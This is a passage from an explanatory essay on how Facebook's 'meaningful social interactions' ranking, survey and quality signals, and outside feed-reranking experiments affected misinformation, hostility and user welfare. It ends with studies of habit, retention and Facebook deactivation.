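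Facebook already had reason to doubt that people wanted such posts. Its *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes posts that went viral although many people said they weren't interested in seeing them. The main example was hoaxes, which drew many comments and reshares.

### Points for what happens further down the chain

The example so far counts only what the viewer does. Facebook also used a prediction called "downstream MSI", which estimated how much people would share or comment on a post as it passed from one resharer to the next. The more interaction the system expected further down the chain, the more likely it was to show the post at the start. A simple way to write this is

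$V=\text{MSI}(u,i)+\lambda\,\Pr(\text{reshare}\mid u,i)\times E[\text{later points}\mid\text{reshare}]$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on later interactions. Facebook has not published its version. In the example, the viewer has a 6 percent chance of resharing the political post. If a reshare would lead to 150 points of interaction among other people and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 0.06 × 150 = 0.9. The stranger's post then scores about 2.03 and overtakes the photo, which nobody would reshare.

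This term means a person may see a post because of what their friends' friends will do with it, even if they have little interest in it. The term also weakens the preference for close ties, since each reshare can take a post further from the people who know its author.

Facebook's researchers wrote in internal memos that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". They did not fully explain why, but a post continues along a chain of reshares only if it moves someone at each step to pass it on, and a false story about a crime can do that better than a correction or a baby photo. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", meaning posts whose viewers are neither friends nor followers of the original author.

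### What Facebook's tests found

MSI did much of what the business wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. They also report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz describes an internal review from November 2019 that lists daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their News Feeds among the measures that rose during 2018. Both accounts could be true if people read the feed for longer but spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, though neither confirms this.

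The evidence that users benefited is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout test in which MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. For example, if 2,000 out of every 10,000 people would have given the top answer without MSI, 2,010 would have given it with MSI. In later tests with large samples, the effects on satisfaction with the News Feed and on its relevance were borderline or not statistically significant. The same was true of the effect on whether people thought the feed showed them the people who mattered to them, which was the purpose of the change.

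Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to compare the new ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. This null result is fairly informative because, if the two groups were of equal size, a survey that large would usually detect an average difference as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. Cunningham and colleagues note that even large ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, so an ordinary experiment would miss most of these effects. Even with an average effect near zero, the new ranking could have benefited some people and harmed others.

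In 2018, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were also more trustworthy. But when data scientists surveyed people repeatedly that summer, many felt the quality of their feeds had gone down.

A holdout also underestimates any harm MSI causes by changing what publishers and politicians post, because they write the same posts for both groups. If they respond to MSI by posting angrier material, the holdout group's feed gets angrier too.

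### How publishers and parties responded

Facebook did not expect every meaningful conversation to be friendly. A speaker for the company told publishers that it wanted news on Facebook to be "a place where people can disagree", according to *Advice from Facebook for reaching wider audiences after the latest newsfeed updates*. Posts that only asked for likes or comments would not count as meaningful, and Facebook could show them to fewer people.

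In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about which posts were succeeding under the new rules. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

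BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own researchers found some support for Peretti's account. A November 2018 memo reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same pattern appeared in many of the 13 other popular publishers and sites examined. The memo's author compared the result to feeding users fast food. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, because a provocative headline can attract both, but a publisher deciding what to write next has the same incentive either way.

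Political parties described a similar pressure. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what parties in several European countries had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some parties had told Facebook that they shifted their policy positions toward what did well on the platform.

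The parties' accounts fit both the formula and what BuzzFeed had seen, and parties gain little by telling Facebook that they have become nastier. However, politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for attacks they would have made anyway, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. The evidence from public data is weaker. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US party pages between 2016 and 2021. By the fall of 2018, engagement with Republican pages had risen markedly on Facebook but not on Twitter. The timing is consistent with MSI having caused the rise, but Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

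Responding to the Journal's findings, Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", since partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Facebook similarly told staff in a 2021 memo that it was not the chief cause of polarization. Stone is right that a formula introduced in 2018 can't explain a trend that began before Facebook existed. But the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, that MSI gave publishers and parties a reason to post more outrage, and that can be true even though the divisions are older than Facebook.

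### What happened when Facebook changed the weights

Facebook's formula once counted a "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" reaction as five likes, as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out. The "angry" reaction became the most famous part of the formula, partly because many readers mistakenly thought Facebook had singled out anger. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed as a whole.

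Those points answer the charge of favoritism, but giving reactions five times the weight of likes still caused problems because it promoted posts that drew angry reactions. A staff member had asked early on whether the weight would fill the feed with controversial posts. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. Cho notes in *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* that "wow" and "haha" were also more common on toxic posts.

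Facebook usually dealt with a bad post by cutting its score, sometimes by half. This often worked, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top. Changing the weights avoids this problem because it prevents some of those points from accumulating.

Accounts differ on when Facebook first reduced the weight of the angry reaction. Techdirt dates a cut from five points to four to 2018, but according to an internal note that Metz describes, all reactions still had the same weight in December 2019. By 2020 the weight was down to 1.5, and that September Facebook announced internally that it would go to zero. Employees chose between zero and 0.5 after asking the communications department which would be "more externally defendable".

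After the change, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. This is the clearest case in the documents of a weight that did harm without helping the business. Facebook also gave up little by removing it, because "angry" was the least used reaction.

Comments were worth much more than reactions. If every reaction to the political post in the earlier example were angry, removing those reactions would lower its score only from 3.75 to 3.25. Techdirt reports that Facebook had cut "love" to two points by the end of 2020, so the photo, with an 8% chance of a "love" reaction, would fall from 1.30 to 1.06. If comments were still worth 30 points, the political post would still score about three times as much as the photo.

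Facebook found the downstream term harder to give up. Early tests showed that reducing it for posts about politics and health helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg extending the change to other subjects. She told colleagues that he was open to a test, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

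This condition meant that fixes for problems caused by MSI were themselves judged by their effect on MSI. If a fix stops people from arguing under a false story, the missing comments count as a loss of meaningful interaction. A team could therefore show that its change reduced misinformation and still fail the launch test. In written answers to the Senate, Facebook (2021) said it would not consider an organization successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Stepanov's memo concerns changes that reduce both, and in that case Zuckerberg wanted to protect engagement.

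Limiting the fix to politics and health also meant that Facebook had to recognize those subjects automatically. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook plan, states that the company's classifier for political content had poor coverage in many countries at risk of violence. The team therefore proposed a one-month test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. The test would compare removing the downstream term from all posts with slowing fast-moving reshares and with demoting posts that were two or more reshares from their source. None of these methods depends on classifying text in languages such as Burmese or Amharic. The team planned to track inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and the number of sessions.

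In 2021 Facebook went further for political content and stopped giving any weight to predictions that someone would comment on or share a post. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits. Hagey and Horwitz don't give figures for how this change or the removal of the downstream term affected engagement, so the result for the angry reaction may not apply to them.

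### Was it more than engagement?

MSI counted comments, which are better informed than clicks because people write them after seeing the post. But a comment is often not a judgment of the post's value. A Facebook user who wrote three sentences to explain that a post was false added 30 points to its score, whereas a YouTube viewer who dislikes a video can give it one star. None of the interactions in the December note lowered a post's score.

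The survey of 69,000 people brought users' judgments into the formula, but only once and only about kinds of feedback. A particular conversation could count as meaningful without anyone saying it was worth having. Facebook later excluded some obvious failures from the metric, such as deleted comments and single-character comments. It also ran separate surveys asking whether posts were "worth your time" or "good for the world".

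The bonus for interactions between close connections is the best argument that MSI was something new. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay observes that a system trained on engagement should be able to learn whether a person responds more to friends or to brands. Engineers who add a bonus for friends by hand are overriding what the system has learned, and the essay interprets this as an attempt to increase long-term satisfaction by giving up some immediate engagement. The finding that people valued posts from close connections more suggests that this part of the design was sound. The rest of the formula rewarded immediate engagement, with more weight on comments and reshares, and the downstream term rewarded the same behavior among strangers.

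The company's decisions after the launch also suggest that it valued MSI mainly for bringing people back. In April 2018 Facebook found that the new ranking was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. It responded by relying less on MSI there and recommending more video, although three months earlier Zuckerberg had given that kind of passive viewing as a reason for switching to MSI. By the end of September it was using a mix of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer effectively increased sessions, and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

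## Do survey and quality signals reduce harmful content?

Facebook tried two ways of limiting the false and hostile posts that MSI rewarded. It surveyed people about posts they had seen and ranked posts by their predicted answers, and it gave posts or publishers quality scores. Harmful content here means misinformation, harassment, hostile posts, and posts the viewer doesn't want.

There was some reason to think that surveying users would help reduce harmful content. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Cunningham and colleagues, who quote this remark, add that many people at their workshop had found that lower-quality posts got more engagement, especially posts about politics and health. A survey can correct the ranking of posts that people click on and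 then regret, but it will do less about false or hostile posts that people like.

### Was the post worth it?

In 2020, Facebook ran a 15-day test that added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite an internal document, don't say how many users were included or how the test affected their activity.

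That is a large reduction from adding one term to a formula. When Meta later ranked Reels by how well they matched people's interests, content that broke its rules fell by only 0.34 percent. The two figures measure different things, but the wording of the survey questions may explain part of the gap, since a false story can still match someone's interests. The gap may also be partly because Facebook applied the 2020 change only to political posts, where ranking by predicted comments and reshares had done the most harm. Even after that change, 88 percent of misinformation views remained, and some of those viewers presumably believed what they read and thought it worth their time.

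Facebook then adopted the idea more widely. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Election Law Blog, surveys had shown that users were tired of strife, and the company began to favor political and health posts that people considered worth their time over posts that merely riled them up.

Another test used predicted dislikes to rank posts. Facebook users leave only about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, so the raw counts are little use for ranking most posts. Engineers instead trained a model on light forms of negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, to predict whether each user would dislike a post. Ranking with these predictions reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 percent.

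The same change raised answers to three survey questions, by 3.3 percent for "worth your time", 3.9 percent for "helps to understand political issues" and 4.3 percent for "leads to useful political discussions". The model learned from clicks on the X and not from these surveys, so the answers are fairly independent evidence that users preferred the new feed. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the length or size of this test, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted.

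Users' judgments are also useful outside English, where software that recognizes harmful text may work poorly. In 2019 Facebook asked people in 20 countries whether comments were high or low quality. Comments they rated highly had less bullying and incivility. According to internal documents, models trained on the answers also performed well in languages other than English.

### Good or bad for the world?

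Both tests measured, in effect, what a post was worth to its reader. Facebook also asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", a question that lets people object to a post they enjoyed. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe what happened when the company tried to use the answers.

Survey respondents were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. Engineers trained a model to predict that answer for every post and demoted the posts most likely to receive it. This reduced the amount of objectionable content users saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. The team wrote in an internal summary that the results were good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

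The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. If a post that users would call bad for the world scores 10 and the next post scores 6, halving the first score to 5 would move that post below the second, but cutting it by 20 percent to 8 would leave it on top. Facebook approved the weaker version, which left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds and did not reduce sessions or time spent. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, told the reporters that Facebook never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

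The fall in sessions might have been temporary, since users in Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms were more active after one month but less active after two years. If demoting "bad for the world" posts works the same way, the stronger version, which Facebook rejected because it reduced sessions, would eventually have increased them. But that holdout mainly tested penalties on clickbait and ad-filled pages, which disappoint the people who click on them. A partisan who loves an inflammatory post has no such reason to use Facebook less, so the loss could have been permanent. Facebook would have needed a long holdout of the stronger version to find out.

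Former employees say Facebook chose this question to match its existing measures of misinformation. If so, a drop in misinformation is weak evidence that users in general object to misinformation. The survey would then partly reflect Facebook's own judgment of quality, which users had endorsed.

Facebook made a much more direct quality judgment after the November 2020 election, when false claims of fraud were spreading. Zuckerberg agreed to increase the weight of the company's secret "news ecosystem quality" scores for publishers, which normally played a minor part in ranking. CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, while hyperpartisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, said the company had always meant the change to be temporary.

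### What Twitter users said they wanted

Facebook's tests are known mostly from short internal summaries. The most complete public comparison between engagement and users' own judgments comes from Twitter (now X). For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked 806 American users in February 2023 to judge tweets from their own feeds. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 sets of answers.

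Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked how each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made the participant feel, and whether it was political. If it was, they also asked which way it leaned, whether it was hostile toward the other side, and whether it changed the participant's opinion of people on the left and right. The last question for every tweet was whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

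The chronological feed matters as a comparison because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order. By comparing each person's two feeds, the researchers could estimate what the ranking added:

$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\left(\bar Y_u^{\text{engagement}}-\bar Y_u^{\text{chronological}}\right)$

Here $\bar Y_u$ is person $u$'s average answer to one question across a feed, and $N$ is the number of people. The researchers divided the result by the standard deviation in the chronological feed. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

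| Effect of the engagement feed | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 | |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 | |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 | |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

For hostility, Milli and colleagues counted every nonpolitical tweet as zero, so a feed with more political tweets would score higher even if those tweets were no more hostile. The figures for anger don't have this problem, because the right-hand column compares political tweets only with other political tweets, and the difference there is larger. The results were broadly the same when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labeled the tweets.

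People slightly preferred the engagement feed overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site. So the ranking was selecting political tweets that held people's attention but they said they didn't want.

The researchers next built a third feed from each person's answers. The two original feeds shared an average of 2.35 tweets, leaving about 18 distinct tweets to rank. The researchers scored each "yes" as 1, each "indifferent" as 0 and each "no" as −1, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement feed, this stated-preference feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

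But nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers saw fewer tweets of any kind from the other side. A Democrat's feed would lose insults to Democrats but keep insults to Republicans, and the reverse would be true for a Republican's. Both would find their feeds more pleasant, but the insults would still reach the people most inclined to agree with them. The new feed and the engagement feed also did not differ significantly in their effect on what readers thought of either side.

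This was surprising because earlier research by Agan and colleagues had suggested that asking people what they want to see would make feeds less one-sided. They found that on Facebook, ranking by engagement showed people more from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them less. One explanation is that people click on members of their own group out of habit but don't endorse doing so when asked. But people may endorse favoring their own political side even on reflection, in which case a better survey won't remove that bias.

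Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties by hostility instead of at random. Suppose a person answers "yes" to six tweets, "indifferent" to seven and "no" to five. A ten-tweet feed would include the six and fill the other four places from the seven, choosing tweets that don't attack anyone. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side, and it never overruled a "yes" or a "no". A quality signal can therefore reduce hostile content a lot even when it only decides between tweets that users are indifferent to.

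Nobody used the stated-preference feed, and the researchers built it from a small pool of posts, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform could search thousands of posts and might find civil ones from the other political side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The feed's one-sidedness is therefore a warning about ranking by stated preference, but a larger trial could find less of it.

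### Reranking feeds from the outside

Researchers have since altered feeds while people were using them. Software scores the posts in these experiments, so the experiments test the effect of adding a quality score that users did not ask for.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Americans who used X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight warning signs, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as harmful and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

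After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, the extension spent a week moving these posts far down the feed for one group and adding more of them for another, each with its own control group. The first group saw 91 percent fewer of the posts than its controls. On a scale from 0 to 100, this group ended the study 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, while extra exposure made people 2.5 degrees colder. The first group also reported about 5 points less anger when asked while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X.

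The preprint found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* published the paper in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. ScienceBlog and The Decoder report that in the published version, people whose feeds showed less partisan animosity spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see.

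In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of changes for longer. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five new rankings, which changed how Facebook, Reddit and X appeared on their desktop computers for up to six months around the 2024 election. Two rankings reordered posts to favor qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also demoted insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts. One used posts that broke stereotypes about the parties, and the other used posts that a language model predicted would interest both sides. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

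Together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. Only the ranking that demoted insults and the one that added news clearly reduced it on their own. People spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X.

Users' reports of their experience got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The evidence for this decline is statistically stronger than the evidence for the fall in hostility, which just passed the usual threshold in a study with ten main outcomes. Most of the decline came from adding news and from replacing political posts with surprising ones. The ranking that demoted insults and outrage did not significantly worsen people's experience. Stray and colleagues don't know what caused the decline, but they suggest that unfamiliar accounts may have displaced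 posts people valued, and that bad news and contrary views can be unpleasant. A platform judging these rankings by satisfaction would probably have dropped the one that added news, although it reduced hostility as much as any other.

An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, found a clearer benefit for users. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), a team led by William Brady assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third demoted posts from people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely to appear.

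The engagement feed showed about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. The third feed showed fewer toxic posts and posts expressing outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left. The third feed also combined several changes, so the result doesn't show which ones people liked.

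Brady's team also found that people with the engagement feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. A satisfaction survey could not have detected this harm, because these people did not know they were mistaken.

In the three experiments, people didn't seem to mind losing hostile posts, and some were happier without them. They were less pleased when researchers gave them something else to read. The effect on a platform's business is less certain, since time spent on the platform fell in some cases and rose in others.

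### Which harms can users report?

Users' own reports work well for posts that people don't want. The viewer knows whether a post was boring, disgusting or misleadingly titled, and Facebook's dislike test suggests that a model can use that knowledge to improve the feed for everyone. The main danger is that an average across all users could hide harm to a few of them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which are harmless to most viewers but could hurt someone with an eating disorder, who may also be eager to watch them. For this reason, a change they cite at YouTube aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 percent of users who saw the most of it.

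Measuring harassment also depends on what people report, but the reports have to come from the targets. A message that looks harmless to an outside rater may be frightening if it comes from a former partner. Meta therefore ran a regular survey asking people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had experienced bullying and other problems in the past week. In 2020, responses to this kind of question showed that recent changes to Instagram had made bullying less severe, although just as many people experienced it. A survey of viewers would be much less useful, because a humiliating video that fifty classmates enjoy would get a high average rating even if its subject complained.

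Some users report posts to silence opponents, so platforms can't remove every post that draws a complaint. Several companies limit the influence of complaints or give less weight to those from users who appear to abuse reporting.

Hostility toward a political or social group is harder to reduce with surveys, since the people who see it are often satisfied and the people it hurts may never be asked. One way to keep using feedback from users is to favor posts that both sides approve of. Suppose 95 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans like post A, while 50 percent of each like post B. With equal numbers in each party, A has the higher average approval, 55 percent to 50. If the platform instead ranks posts by their approval in whichever party likes them less, B ranks higher, 50 percent to 15.

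A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality and to use more respectful language. Twitter used a related method to choose which user-written corrections to show under misleading tweets. In the closest test in a live feed, Stray and colleagues replaced political posts with ones that both parties were predicted to value. Hostility between the parties did not fall significantly, and people spent less time on X. For now, the better-supported way to reduce this kind of harm is to identify and demote hostile posts, whether or not their readers approve.

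Misinformation is the clearest case where platforms need a judgment from someone other than the viewer, as YouTube recognized when it demoted borderline videos that some viewers loved. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025) likewise describes reducing the distribution of problematic or low-quality posts in everyone's feed, regardless of what individual users say about them.

A bug at Facebook gives some idea of how much such demotions matter. The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media* reports that engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in October 2021. The News Feed was spreading posts that fact-checkers had reviewed instead of suppressing them, and views of those posts rose by as much as 30 percent worldwide.

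When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. This seems to contradict the studies of Twitter and Bluesky, where chronological feeds were less hostile. Quality scores also explain this result, because the switch to a chronological feed removed them along with the engagement ranking.

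These judgments need to be about particular posts or publishers. In late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board decided to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, which treated a careful report and a hoax on the same subject alike. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is Impossible To Do Well* describes internal research finding that the demotion cut views of high-quality news publishers especially sharply and let less trustworthy material fill more of the feed.

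Outside data shows a different pattern. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked more than five million posts by 40 news organizations and found that reactions to them fell by 78 percent over those years, with low-quality sources losing the most. The internal research measured views, while the outside study counted reactions over a longer period, during which Meta may have corrected some of the early damage. Even so, reliable publishers lost much of their Facebook audience to a policy that didn't distinguish them from the sources it should have targeted.

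## Does returning to a platform mean that the user is better off?

Engineers who train recommenders on return visits usually take a return as a sign that the user got something worthwhile. They have a respectable argument. Users can easily leave one app for another, and someone who has kept coming back for months has had hundreds of chances to stop. That person also knows far more about the app than someone who clicks on a headline knows about the article.

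Some evidence supports the argument. Facebook's clickbait holdout showed that people eventually use a platform less if its feed keeps disappointing them. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for "tolerance", which means continuing with an item after realizing that it isn't interesting. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, tolerance was a recurring source of wasted time and frustration. On shopping and short-video platforms, people who showed more tolerance were less active. When the researchers stopped a video platform's recommender from counting such views as ordinary interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67 percent. That is more than ten times RLUR's gain at Kuaishou, though on a different platform.

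A retention objective can therefore penalize some bad recommendations that a click objective rewards. But Zou and colleagues also cite research showing that people return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Interpreting a return requires knowing whether the person decided to come back and what would have happened if they had stayed away.

### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host wonders whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without much worry.

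Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability $p$ the item tempts it, and the user goes straight on to the next one without thinking about leaving. The reflective self gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability $q$. For every item, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else they could be doing. They count only the reflective self's gains and losses as the user's welfare.

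A session then has two parts. At first the reflective self is glad to be there. This lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each item brings a net gain of $\bar v-W$. Once the reflective self has had enough, it would like to leave, but it has to wait for an item that doesn't tempt the impulsive self. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which cost $W$ each and bring nothing. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

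$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it doesn't if the expected benefit is negative.

Here is an invented example with $\bar v=1.5$ and $W=1$. At the start, $q$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.5.

| Version of the feed | Items watched gladly | Items watched after wanting to stop | Session length | Net benefit |
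|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| Better videos ($q$ = 0.923) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More tempting videos ($p$ = 0.80) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more tempting ($p$ = 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

Better videos and more tempting videos each lengthen the session from 11 items to 14. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart, although better videos raise the user's benefit from 4 to 5.5 and more tempting ones cut it to 1. If the company raises $p$ further, to 0.86, the user's expected benefit from visiting becomes negative and they stop opening the app. Engineers would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues call quitting in this way going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

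In the model, some temptation can make the user better off. Jokes in a science video, for instance, may make it both better and harder to stop watching. Suppose that each item in the earlier example is worth 1.5 when $p$ is zero, and 0.04 more for every 0.1 added to $p$. The user's benefit is then highest at $p=0.5$, where sessions average 11 items and the benefit is 6, compared with 5 without any temptation. As $p$ rises further, sessions keep getting longer until they reach about 19 items, and by then the benefit has fallen to zero.

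In the model, retention is a partial guide to whether users are better off. Users return only if their reflective self expects them to be no worse off. A retention objective would therefore stop a company from taking the last step, which makes the user quit. It would do little to prevent the fall from 4 to 1, because a user who expects to gain 1 still returns. In practice, people have better things to do on some days than on others, so users who gained little would skip more days, and retention would reflect part of the loss.

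This reassurance holds only if the reflective self opens the app and accurately forecasts the session. Kleinberg and colleagues also leave out habit. They treat each session as independent of earlier ones, whereas in formal models of addiction, past use changes how much a person wants the next dose.

### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested whether app use is habit-forming in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid one group to spend less time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day during that time, and in the three weeks after the payments ended it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group. If people judged each session on its merits, their use should have returned to its old level as soon as the payments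 stopped, so some of their earlier use was apparently due to habit.

The economists gave another group a tool for setting their own daily limits, without paying them to use it. This group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. People who always do what they planned wouldn't need such a tool, so the fall is evidence that some participants had been using their phones more than they wanted to. Participants were also partly unaware of this problem, so the reflective self doesn't forecast as well as Kleinberg and colleagues assume.

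Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, and people who volunteer for a study of screen time may have more trouble limiting it than most people do. They also measured minutes, so we can't tell from their result how much of the unwanted time came from opening an app too often and how much from staying too long. If much of it came from opening the app too often, a recommender trained to shorten the time between visits would be rewarded in part for strengthening a habit that users want to weaken.

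### Paying people to leave

A more direct test is to take the platform away from some users. If people return because it makes their lives better, those users should feel worse without it.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 2,897 Facebook users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarized and reported greater well-being.

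After four weeks without Facebook, they used it much less than before the break and put a lower price on it. This is harder to reconcile with the argument for retention, because they already had plenty of experience with Facebook, yet the break still changed their estimate of what it was worth.

Academics and Meta's own researchers together ran the much larger follow-up, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). They recruited people who spent at least 15 minutes a day on one of the two platforms and offered 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They offered the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week, so that both groups knew they were in a study about deactivation. At the end, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over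 the past four weeks.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 standard deviations | 0.041 standard deviations |
| Where this would move the median user | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Time on the platform's app | 37 minutes a day less | 20 minutes a day less |
| Time on all apps | 9 minutes a day less | No significant change |

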